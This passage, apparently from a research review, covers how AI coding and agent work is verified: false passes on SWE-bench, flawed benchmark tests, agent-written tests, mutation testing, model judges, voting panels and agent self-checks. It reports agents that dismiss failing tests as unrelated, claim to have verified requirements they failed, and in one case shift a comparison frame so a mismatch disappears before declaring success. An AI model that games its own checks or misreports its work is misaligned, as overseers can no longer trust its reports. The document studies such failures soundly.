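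The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, although all of them had been good enough to merge at the time. To adjust for strict and inconsistent reviewing, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If a model passes the tests on 70% of tasks and maintainers would merge its patches for 34%, the raw gap is 36 points. The adjustment raises the merge rate to 50% and reduces the gap to 20 points. Across the five models, it reduced the average gap from 34.9 points to 24.2. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would turn down roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

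Maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't resolve the issue, broke other code, or was poorly written, for example verbose or out of line with the project's conventions. Tests like these don't measure style. The gap therefore reflects both false passes and the maintainers' broader criteria, so it doesn't show that half of the patches failed to fix the bug.

The mix of problems changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't work properly. With Claude Opus 4, many tasks moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved that quality. METR found that merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but considers this weak evidence. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1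 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

The agents in METR's study had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. Better prompting might also fix many of the quality problems, so METR doesn't claim that agents can't pass review. The reviewers lacked the automated checks that projects normally run. They may also have recognised some of the human patches, in which case the 68% baseline is too high and the adjusted gap is too large. The study used a single scaffold, and its models are now more than a year old.

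The maintainers also looked at 31 patches from 27 tasks that the tests had rejected. They found a valid patch for only one of those tasks, which suggests that false rejections are rare. A larger audit of the same benchmark found many more, though it deliberately focused on cases where they were likely.

### Correct code that fails

Overly strict tests make agents look worse than they are. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description for 59.4% of the tasks.

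In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task was to make a diagram tool show the data types that programmers had declared in their code. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a working solution that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description didn't cover. For a task in SymPy, a mathematics library, the description covered one bug, but the tests came from a code change that fixed three. Models often fixed the described bug and failed the tests for the other two.

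For a task like the first one, the true-pass rate is close to zero, and retrying helps only if the agent guesses the name or remembers it from training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it knew about the parameter from Django's release notes. Strict tests can favour a model that saw the answer in training over one that solves the problem in its own way.

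OpenAI found about 82 flawed tasks, which is 16% of the whole benchmark even if the remaining 362 tasks have no flaws. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that only 5% to 10% of the tasks are flawed. That estimate seems too low given OpenAI's count, although the two groups may have used different standards.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, but later audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

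Some tests were too strict, and some descriptions were misleading or left out requirements that the tests enforced. Other tests checked too little and let incomplete fixes through. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents named it in 4.1%.

Models can pass some of the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro. The best pass rate had already reached 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks were broken, the model with that score must have passed at least a third of them. Some of those passes may be incomplete fixes, and others may be lucky guesses or solutions remembered from training. To correct a benchmark score, a team therefore has to examine the individual runs rather than add or subtract the share of broken tasks.

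### Tests that agents write

A new bug often has no test yet, so many agents write their own. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, studied how much this helps. They first analysed 3,000 runs, in which six models each attempted all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks with the same simple scaffold. Models that wrote tests in more of their runs did not tend to solve more tasks. GPT-5.2 created new test files in only 2.4% of its runs and solved 71.8% of the tasks, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them in 97.6% and solved 63.4%.

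Much of the agents' test code printed values instead of checking them. An assertion fails if its condition is false, whereas a print statement only displays a value for the agent to read. All five models that wrote enough test files to compare used more print statements than assertions. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, averaged about 20 print statements and 5 assertions on the tasks it solved. Printed values help an agent see what the code does, but the agent still has to notice when one is wrong.

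Chen and colleagues then ran four of the models again with different instructions:

| Model | New instruction | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | +9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 317 | 304 | −49% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 300 | 291 | −33% |

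None of the changes in the number of tasks solved was statistically significant. GPT-5.2 solved 27 new tasks but failed 27 it had solved before, so its total stayed the same. This turnover could come from chance alone, since each model attempted each task only once per set of instructions.

These results don't show that testing is useless. Agents without new test files could still run the project's existing tests or try out code directly. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. The outcome measure is also weak. A task counted as solved if it passed the benchmark's own tests, so the experiment would record no benefit if an agent's tests caught an error that the benchmark's tests miss.

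Tests that an agent writes can repeat the misunderstanding behind its patch, as in the shop's report. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on 449 tasks in which 229 patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 176 from GPT-4o passed model-written tests. Of these, 50 of Claude's and 58 of GPT-4o's failed hidden tests. After the models revised their patches using feedback from the generated tests, 22 more patches from each model passed those tests, but the number that also passed the hidden tests rose by only 8 for Claude and 9 for GPT-4o.

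Many generated tests are incorrect. *REAgent* (2026) counted a test as correct if it failed on the original bug, passed after the developers' fix and did not wrongly report damage to other features. Only 13% of tests met this standard when a model wrote them without further guidance. A method that first worked out the requirements raised the figure to between 23% and 46%. Even these imperfect tests helped agents fix more bugs, perhaps because a test can point an agent towards a problem even when it is too unreliable to show whether the work is finished.

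Deciding which patches to accept is harder. Wu and colleagues report an experiment with SWT-Bench, a benchmark for tests that reproduce bugs, in which generated tests were used to filter patches. Of the patches that passed, 47.8% were correct, but the filter discarded 80% of the correct ones. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) measures whether a generated suite can separate correct patches from wrong ones for each task. In the best setup, 59.29% of suites failed on the bug and passed on the developers' fix, but only 9.21% also judged every sampled patch correctly. Requiring every judgment to be correct is a severe standard, and the labels come from the original benchmarks' imperfect tests. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) likewise finds that coding agents struggle to write strong test suites from specifications.

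### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing measures whether a test suite would notice mistakes. A tool makes many copies of a working program and plants a small fault in each. These faulty copies are called mutants. The tool runs the suite on every mutant, and the share that fail at least one test is the mutation score. Here are four mutants of a correct leap-year function:

| Planted fault | Do the tests for 2023 and 2024 detect it? | A further test that would |
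|---|---|---|
| Always returns "yes" | Yes | None needed |
| Treats every century year as a leap year | No | 1900 |
| Treats no century year as a leap year | No | 2000 |
| Checks divisibility by 2 instead of 4 | No | 2022 |

The original two tests have 100% coverage but a mutation score of 25%. Adding the three years in the last column raises the score to 100%. Unlike a coverage figure, each surviving mutant shows the tester what kind of input is missing.

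In the second stage of SWE-ABS, a language model applies this idea by writing mutants that look like plausible fixes for the bug. The model's first set of new tests exposed at least one wrong patch in 190 tasks. Adding tests for code that had not yet run raised this only to 198, while adding tests aimed at the surviving mutants raised it to 251.

Mutation testing takes computing time because the suite has to run again for each mutant. A suite that takes two minutes needs about 33 hours for 1,000 mutants unless the runs happen in parallel. The method also requires judgment, because some mutants are not faulty. Replacing 400 with 16 in the leap-year rule, for example, leaves the function correct for every year, since any number divisible by both 100 and 16 is also divisible by 400. No correct test can detect this mutant, so someone has to recognise it and leave it out. In SWE-ABS, three language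 models voted on whether each mutant behaved differently.

The cost is modest for a benchmark. SWE-ABS cost $4.98 for each task whose tests it strengthened, or about $1,250 in total, not counting the researchers' manual check of all 500 tasks. UTBoost, which also adds tests but doesn't use mutants, cost $80 per strengthened task because it strengthened only ten.

Even so, mutants of a reference solution may not resemble the mistakes that agents make. On the three benchmarks where Yao and colleagues compared the methods, SWE-ABS caught only 10% of the runs that their own audit refuted. That audit examines each patch separately and cost roughly $9 per run. A cheaper version audits a few runs per task and reuses the resulting tests on the others. It caught 72% of the same runs for 15% of the price, but the full audit had not refuted slightly more than half of the runs it rejected.

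All these audits rely on a reference solution, which an agent working on a new problem doesn't have. A team can still plant faults in the agent's own code, but this reveals little about what the agent left out. The function that only checks divisibility by 4 has no rule for centuries, so a tool can't plant a fault in that rule. Tests for 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024 could detect every fault planted in the function, and it would still be wrong for 1900.

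## Language models as judges of other models' work

No test suite exists for much of what agents produce, such as a research report, a reply to a customer or a series of clicks through an office program. A common substitute is to have a language model judge the work. A model judge can assess many kinds of work, but it has only the evidence it receives, tends to accept work that looks right, and often makes the same mistakes as the model that did the work.

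### What a judge receives and returns

In the simplest setup, the scaffold sends the judge the task, the candidate and instructions. It may add a reference answer or a rubric (a written list of criteria). The judge writes out its reasoning and then gives a score or a verdict such as "correct" or "incorrect".

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of judging as a function that takes the work and the supplied context and returns a verdict. If the decisive evidence is in neither the input nor the judge's training, more reasoning won't produce it. That evidence may be about the outside world, such as whether a file exists, or it may be a fact the judge doesn't know, such as the current recommended dose of a drug. In the shop's case, a judge given the bug report, the two changed lines and the test results would probably approve the fix, because none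 of them includes the code for the yearly summary.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured this effect at a simulated customer-support desk. A script produced correct runs, and a program then inserted a single fault into copies of them. In one type of fault, the agent issued a refund without first checking that the customer was eligible, but its final reply to the customer was the same as in the correct run.

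The judge was a small model, Qwen2.5 14B. When it saw only the customer's request and the final reply, it did not detect the four types of fault that left the reply unchanged. It flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the fault type, but it flagged the correct versions of those runs just as often. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faulty runs and none of the 100 correct ones.

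The step-by-step judge still overlooked problems in the reply itself. Another fault type added one of four invented promises to the reply. The judge flagged one of these promises every time, but flagged the other three only once in 42 runs. A judge can therefore fail to check evidence it has been given.

### Verifier gain and the choice of judge

Verifier gain, the pass precision minus the solve rate, depends on the solver as well as the judge. For the example verifier from the earlier sections, the gain is 25 percentage points at a solve rate of 10%, 33 at 50% and 8 at 90%, where the maximum possible gain is 10 points.

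Lu and colleagues used this measure to find out which models make useful judges. Their 37 models were all open ones, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the tasks included school mathematics, Sudoku and science questions. Each judge read a problem and a proposed solution, reasoned about them and answered "correct" or "incorrect". The study compared three settings:

- In self-verification, a model judged its own solutions.
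- In the same-family setting, it judged solutions from other models in its family, such as a larger or smaller Llama 3 model.
- In the cross-family setting, it judged solutions from other families.

Verification gave the smallest gains when models checked their own solutions and the largest when they checked solutions from another model family. More accurate solvers gained no more from checking their own work than less accurate ones did. The more accurate solvers were also more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept those from other families. Training models to reason widened this difference.

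One explanation is that a judge is more likely to accept reasoning that resembles its own. To test this, Lu and colleagues measured how similar different models' solutions were. The more a judge's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted.

Another explanation is that some models have already checked their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has caught the errors it can recognise, a second check will find few more. However, counting these phrases doesn't measure whether the checks worked.

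Some of the cross-family advantage may come from the choice of solver rather than judge. When a strong model checks its own work, its solve rate is already high, so there is little room to improve. When it judges other families, many of the solvers are weaker, so there are more errors to catch and they may be more obvious. The study supports using a different model as the judge, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the judge and solver being different. It also counts Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, although the same company makes both.

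### When a majority vote makes things worse

If one judge is unreliable, an obvious remedy is to ask several and take a majority vote. Iyengar worked out exactly when this lowers pass precision. Let T₁ and F₁ be the true-pass and false-pass rates with one judgment, and Tₖ and Fₖ the rates when the majority of k judgments decides. Voting lowers pass precision, and with it the ceiling on retrying, if

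Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁

In other words, voting does harm when it multiplies false passes by a larger factor than true passes.

Suppose there are 100 correct and 100 wrong candidates, and each judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. If the judges err independently, a vote helps, because most wrong candidates fool only a minority of the judges. But suppose instead that 50 of the wrong candidates are plausible and 50 are obviously wrong. Each judge accepts 80% of the plausible ones and none of the others. The false-pass rate of a single judge is still 40%, but voting now has the opposite effect:

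| Judges voting | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted, independent errors | Pass precision | Wrong accepted, shared errors | Pass precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 40 | 69% | 40 | 69% |
| 3 | 97 | 35 | 73% | 45 | 68% |
| 9 | 100 | 27 | 79% | 49 | 67% |

When judges share errors, a vote among three increases true passes by 8% and false passes by 12%. Voting amplifies the majority's verdict, so a wrong answer that most judges tend to accept is almost certain to pass.

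Iyengar found this pattern in real verdicts on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Eight model judges had assessed solutions by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of them. Replacing one randomly chosen judgment with the majority of nine multiplied true passes by 1.026 and false passes by 1.052, so the condition held. But the share of problems for which the system returned a correct answer changed by only −0.3 to +0.1 points, depending on the number of candidates, so the extra judgments were mostly a waste of money.

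The condition didn't hold on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Using nine judgments raised true passes by 7% and cut false passes by 25%. The success rate rose by 1.2 points with 4 candidates per question, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. But when each judgment took as much computing as generating another candidate, always using nine was never the best plan, even on GPQA.

### Judges from different companies

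If shared errors are the problem, judges from different companies might solve it. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested this with pairs of responses for which the better one was already known. They measured the correlation between judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always err together. For n judges with an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges that would carry the same amount of information is roughly

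n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The main panel had ten judges: five open models, each used with two styles of prompt. The average correlation between judges was 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

Stronger judges were more accurate but shared more errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, and each was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs in RewardBench, a benchmark for judges. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one of them alone.

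Adding weak models to a panel of strong ones can bring more independent evidence, but weak models also make more mistakes. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. When Hossain and colleagues added five open models to a panel of six leading ones, the accuracy of the vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5% on RewardBench and from 67.3% to 71.3% on a set of safety questions. On RewardBench, however, the three leading models from different companies did better on their own.

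*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On the main dataset, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. It was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

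This experiment treated the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct label, and a third of the sentence pairs were among those that people disagreed about most. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable readings. Still, the panel was equivalent to only two independent judges on RewardBench too.

These experiments compare judges with each other, whereas Lu and colleagues compared judges with solvers, so both sets of results can be true. A judge from another model family may catch errors that a model misses in its own work, even if adding a second and third judge helps little.

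### Weighting the judges

A plain vote gives good and bad judges equal weight. Giving more weight to the reliable ones should work better, but identifying them normally requires correct answers to check them against. *FUSE* (Lee, Ma et al., 2026) proposes a method that doesn't need those answers.

FUSE relies on patterns of agreement among judges. If judges erred independently, one that often agreed with the others would probably be more reliable than one that agreed only by chance. Because real judges share errors, FUSE first searches for score cutoffs at which their verdicts are closer to independent. It then estimates each judge's reliability, uses these estimates to fit a weighted combination of the scores, and returns the candidate with the highest combined score. The method assumes that more than half of the judges do better than chance.

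Lee and colleagues tested FUSE on several benchmarks, including a harder selection of GPQA questions called GPQA Diamond, the expert-written questions of Humanity's Last Exam, and reworded problems from the shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The system chose among 100 candidates per question on GPQA Diamond and 50 on the other two:

| Benchmark | Random candidate | Best single judge | Plain average of scores | FUSE |
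|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 42.3% | 50.8% | 57.6% | 64.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 52.1% | 53.5% | 51.4% | 54.3% |
| Olympiad shortlist | 53.3% | 59.7% | 63.8% | 63.8% |

On GPQA Diamond, where Llama 3.3 70B produced the candidates, weighting the judges improved on a plain average by almost 7 points. Weighting didn't help on the Olympiad problems, because the judges were about equally good and their errors were close to independent. On Humanity's Last Exam, a plain average did worse than random choice, and FUSE beat random choice by only 2.2 points. That gain would be smaller in normal use, because the researchers excluded questions for which no candidate was correct.

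Kohli had much less success with weighting. Established methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated independent one, even with access to the correct labels. The nine models had similar error rates, between 28% and 36%, so favouring some over others could achieve little. Weighting can reduce the influence of bad judges, but it can't correct errors that the good judges share.

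FUSE also needs many candidates and a verdict on each from several judges (up to 33 in the experiments with Llama models). It always returns a candidate, so it helps to choose the best one but not to decide whether it is good enough.

### Giving the judge better questions and more evidence

A judge may do better if it can look things up. Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*, built such a judge, DeepVerifier, for agents that research questions on the web. To create its rubric, they had people examine failed runs and sort 555 mistakes into 13 types. The most common group of mistakes concerned finding sources, such as relying on the wrong document.

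DeepVerifier then works in four steps:

1. A model summarises the run, listing each source the agent visited and what it found there.
2. The model compares the summary with the list of known mistakes and notes suspicious behaviour.
3. It writes up to three follow-up questions, such as whether a source really supports a claim, and an agent searches for the answers.
4. A judge reads the summary, the suspected mistakes and the new answers, and scores the original answer from 1 to 4.

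The narrow questions matter because an agent that has to check a whole answer tends to solve the whole task again, and may repeat the original mistake. Wan and colleagues tested the full system and two reduced versions on web tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. Their percentages correspond to 48 correct and 42 wrong answers, which gives the following results:

| Version | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Pass precision | Verifier gain |
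|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without a search for evidence | 48 of 48 | 36 of 42 | 57% | 4 points |
| Agent that searches without targeted questions | 45 of 48 | 22 of 42 | 67% | 14 points |
| Full DeepVerifier | 38 of 48 | 12 of 42 | 76% | 23 points |

The false-pass rate fell from 86% to 29% even though all three versions used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same model that had produced the answers. But the true-pass rate also fell, from 100% to 79%. On tasks like these, better evidence can make up for at least some of the weaknesses that a judge shares with the solver.

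DeepVerifier can also send its objections back to the agent, which then tries again. On all 165 GAIA tasks, accuracy rose from about 52% to 60% after four rounds, then slipped to about 59% by the tenth because the judge kept rejecting some correct answers, which the agent replaced with wrong ones. With GPT-4.1, a weaker model in this test, accuracy rose only from 29.5% to 32.5%. The feedback could include the correct answer if the search had found it, so some of the improvement came from extra research rather than checking.

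### Judging whole agent runs

Several studies from the second half of 2026 tested judges on complete records of agents' work. The results depend heavily on how long the task is and how obvious the failures are.

Language models judged agents' work on phone tasks accurately in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which compared their verdicts with human labels of success or failure for 931 runs by four agents in Android apps. The best judge, a simple one that read the task, the list of actions and up to 48 screenshots, agreed with the labels 90.9% of the time. More elaborate judges were no more accurate, though some used several times as much text. Giving judges up to 48 screenshots instead of only the last one raised accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 points, depending on the model. The human labelers agreed with each other on 88.4% of labels before discussing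 their disagreements, so there may be little room for improvement on these tasks.

Longer tasks with subtle mistakes are harder to judge. For *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) had people record themselves carrying out pairs of similar instructions on a computer. Half of the recordings had more than about 120 steps. Swapping the two recordings in a pair matched each instruction with work that looked complete but was wrong. In one case, the instruction was to make a logo with a triangle, but the recording showed someone drawing a pentagon, then colouring and exporting it correctly.

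When Qwen 3.6 27B was given the recordings without the instructions, it rated 98.9% of both the correct and the swapped ones as successful. Nothing in the swapped recordings looked unfinished, so a judge could reject them only by comparing their details with the instructions.

The benchmark's harder part contains 227 correct and 301 wrong combinations of instruction and recording. Some judges received all the material at once, while others worked as agents and used tools to look through it. The published rates give these results:

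| Judge | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Pass precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with tools | 72% | 10% | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 without tools | 56% | 19% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro without tools | 70% | 15% | 78% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B with tools | 75% | 35% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B without tools | 94% | 39% | 65% |

Tools helped GPT-5.5 a great deal but slightly lowered Qwen's pass precision. You et al. also found uneven gains when they compared five agent-based judges on three benchmarks. However, those benchmarks mainly measure preferences between responses, where searching for evidence may matter less.

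The table also shows why a single accuracy figure can mislead. Without tools, Gemini and Qwen have almost the same balanced accuracy (the average of the share of correct work accepted and the share of wrong work rejected), at 77.4% and 77.6%. But Gemini accepts far fewer wrong recordings, so it would be the better judge for an agent that can retry. Qwen would discard less good work, which matters more if there is only one attempt and a person will check the result.

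These figures are not error rates for everyday agent work. The mistakes in *AgentHorizon* are deliberately subtle, and the harder part contains only items that three other models often misjudged. On the easier part, the five judges in the table had balanced accuracies of 84% to 96%. The recordings also show people at work, so they don't include typical agent failures such as getting stuck in a loop.

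A judge's error rates can also change from one agent to the next. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three judges on AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent runs with expert labels. The judges accepted 84% to 88% of the successful runs in the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% of those in the longest third. Long runs may differ from short ones in other ways, so length isn't necessarily the cause. But a team that measures a judge on one agent's short runs could badly underestimate the success rate of another agent that takes more steps.

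Adding more judges doesn't reliably fix a judge's errors, because judges can share errors and a vote can amplify them. Ameur and colleagues recommend having people check a random sample of each agent's runs and using the results to correct the judge's figures. In a simulation with 48 combinations of run length, task type and tool use, checking 12% of runs kept the average error in the estimated success rate at about 2 percentage points. Correcting the judge with error rates from 600 previously labelled runs left an average error of about 19 points, and using 4,800 labelled runs left about 8.

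## Agents checking their own work

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that language models struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Their answers sometimes got worse after they tried to correct them.

An agent can get outside feedback by running its code, opening the files it produced and querying the services it started. Agents now do this almost every time, and their work improves a great deal between the first complete version and the last. But the agent also decides what to check and what result to expect. Its first check misses about four in ten wrong candidates, and a passed check just before it finishes is weak evidence that the work is right.

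### What running the work adds

The 2023 experiments asked models to correct themselves using only their own abilities. A model that misreads a problem may misread it again when it reviews its answer. But Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in models' reasoning and found that a range of open models corrected them as they continued reasoning. Planted errors may be easier to notice, though, than mistakes that come from a model's own misunderstanding.

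When an agent runs its work, it gets evidence that doesn't depend on the model's understanding. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent using GLM-5.2 to complete a proof that n + m = m + n in Coq, a proof checker. One step required showing that the two sides of an equation were equal, given that m = m + 0. The agent replaced every m with m + 0, which changed both sides and left them as different as before. It then ran Coq, which rejected that line and displayed the mismatch. The agent rewrote the step, and the proof passed both Coq and the benchmark's official tests.

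Coq's error message was obvious, but agents are worse at catching errors when a tool returns a wrong result that looks normal. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with faulty tools in which agents flagged 91% of explicit errors but only 59% of plausible wrong values. Most tasks also don't come with a program like Coq that can determine whether the work is correct, so the agent has to devise its own check.

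### How reliable the first check is

To find out how well such checks work, one has to know whether the work was right at the moment the agent checked it. A final grade doesn't reveal that, because the agent may have changed the work afterwards. Luo and colleagues solved this by going back to the first complete candidate in each run. They had ten models attempt the 89 command-line tasks of TerminalBench2.1 three times each, with a simple scaffold that didn't tell them to verify anything. The analysis had four steps:

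1. Three language models read the record of each run and located the first point at which the agent had a complete candidate that it could have submitted.
2. The same three models noted whether the agent then looked for evidence about the candidate, and whether its first round of checks exposed an error.
3. A program started a fresh copy of the environment, repeated the agent's commands up to that point and ran the official tests on the result.
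4. The official tests also graded the agent's final work.

Valid grades were available for 2,498 first candidates. On average across the ten models, agents checked 99.53% of their candidates. Their checks exposed an error in 61.43% of the wrong ones, and the agents repaired 49.36% of the errors they detected. Candidates were wrong 92.65% of the time when a check reported an error, but correct only 51.52% of the time when a check found none.

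That last figure may seem to conflict with another one, which is that 90.25% of correct candidates passed. The two fit together because most first candidates were wrong. Only 31.93% were correct, so 100 typical candidates divide roughly like this:

| | Agent's check finds no error | Agent's check exposes an error |
|---|---|---|
| 32 correct candidates | 29 (true passes) | 3 (false alarms) |
| 68 wrong candidates | 26 (false passes) | 42 (detected errors) |

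Nearly all the correct candidates pass, but so do 26 wrong ones, so 29 of the 55 passes are correct, or about 53%. This calculation is approximate because the published figures are averages of ten models' rates, and combining averages doesn't give exactly the same result as combining each model's own numbers. The table also counts the few checks that produced no usable result as if they had produced one.

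These agents passed about 90% of their correct work (the true-pass rate) and almost 39% of their incorrect work (the false-pass rate). About 52% of the candidates that passed were correct, compared with 32% of all candidates, a verifier gain of about 20 points. Pass precision ranged from 30% for the small model Qwen3.5-9B to 67% for Claude Opus 4.8. Much of that difference comes from the solve rate, since 12% of Qwen's first candidates and 49% of Claude's were correct. The detection rate ranged from 49% to 72%, and the strongest models were towards the lower end.

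The definition of a check was broad enough to include listing a file to confirm that it exists, and if the file was there, the candidate passed. The 99.53% figure therefore shows that agents nearly always look at their work, but it doesn't show that they test it thoroughly. A visible error also counted as detected even if the agent overlooked it at first, so in some of the "failed repairs" the agent may never have noticed the problem.

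The labels contain some error. The three models that read the records agreed exactly on the location of the first candidate in 74% of runs and on the outcome of the check in 85%. A majority vote settled most of the rest. Their accuracy was between 77% and 87% on 20 records that people had reviewed.

### How much agents improve after the first candidate

Accuracy rose from 31.93% for the first candidates to 57.34% for the final work, and every model gained between 14.6 and 36.5 percentage points. In 2023, by contrast, models often gained nothing from rechecking their work.

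Fixing errors that the first check exposed explains only part of the improvement. Multiplying out each model's own detection and repair rates gives an average gain of about 18.5 points. Most of the rest presumably comes from wrong candidates that passed the first check but that the agent fixed later, after further tests or changes. The 51.52% figure therefore describes the first check, not the agent's final work.

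The gain also includes the ordinary work of fixing a draft, because the first complete candidate is often code that the agent has never run, as in the Coq example. The experiment had no comparison group of agents that couldn't check their work, so it doesn't show how much accuracy would have risen without any checks.

Luo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between repair rate and final accuracy across the ten models. This correlation does not show that repair skill alone decides success. The two numbers are linked by definition, because a successful repair counts as a correct final result, and a model that is good at solving tasks will probably be good at both writing and repairing solutions.

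### Why a final pass tells so little

Two studies of coding agents looked at the last check before the agent finished instead of the first. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents build 73 software features in successive stages and ran hidden tests after each stage. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten agents series of 20 requests from the histories of 140 real projects, again with hidden tests after each one. In both studies, agents usually ended with a passing test of their own. This is how much that pass was worth:

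| What the agent had just checked | Correct among all | Correct among those that passed the agent's check |
|---|---|---|
| First candidates (Luo and colleagues) | 32% | 52% |
| Finished stages (Wang and colleagues) | 50.4% | 52.7% |
| Finished stages that followed a correct stage (Wang and colleagues) | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| Finished requests (Cuadron and Gupta) | 91.4% | 91.7% |

The first check in a run distinguishes correct work from incorrect work fairly well, but the last check barely does. This is probably because an agent whose test fails usually keeps working until it passes, so the errors that remain are ones its tests can't reveal. Wrong submissions therefore follow a passing test nearly as often as correct ones do. In the study by Cuadron and Gupta, agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, and 59% of the wrong submissions came after the tests passed.

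The small gains in the last three rows mean that someone who receives finished work learns almost nothing from being told that the agent's tests pass. The tests may still have helped the agents during the work, since the figures don't include errors that the agents found and fixed along the way.

A failing final test should be more informative, but agents usually dismiss it. In *FeatureArc*, 367 stages ended on a failing test. In 321 of them, the agent stated that the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before, but in only 23 of those 321 had it run the same test on the original code. The agents weren't always wrong to carry on, since 45.2% of the 367 stages passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour. Still, Cuadron and Gupta examined 300 wrong submissions and found at least 43 in which the agent's output had named a test that the submission later failed in grading, and the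 agent's last mention of that test still reported a failure.

### Self-made acceptance criteria

Benchmarks hide their official tests from the agent, and outside benchmarks such tests often don't exist. The agent has to turn the task description into an acceptance criterion it can check. If this criterion differs from the real one, the agent can meet it and still fail the task.

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of models and scaffolds, examines runs of Kimi K3 with the openJiuwen scaffold on 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. The agent failed 45 of them. It ended 35 of the failed runs with a final report, and in each report it claimed to have verified every requirement. If it also made this claim in all 18 successful runs, the claim would have been true in only 18 of 53 cases, or 34%.

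In three of the 35 runs, the agent saw a discrepancy but blamed something other than its work. It blamed a fault in its own test program in one run, a problem it believed it had already fixed in another, and behaviour that had supposedly been there from the start in the third. Each time, the official tests failed on the point the agent had dismissed.

The clearest case is a task to design the chip for an 8-bit game console. The picture the chip produced in simulation had to match a reference image pixel by pixel. The agent received a test program for the console but not the reference image, so it had to find its own way to check the picture. Li and colleagues compared two runs by Kimi K3, one with openJiuwen and one with the DeepSeek Harness scaffold.

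In the openJiuwen run, the agent wrote a software model of the console and compared the model's picture with the chip's. It made real repairs that removed more than 99% of the mismatch, but a small difference remained. The agent then kept the chip's picture at frame 40 but moved the model's ahead to frame 60, and the mismatch fell to zero. The agent took this as proof that the chip was exact to the pixel.

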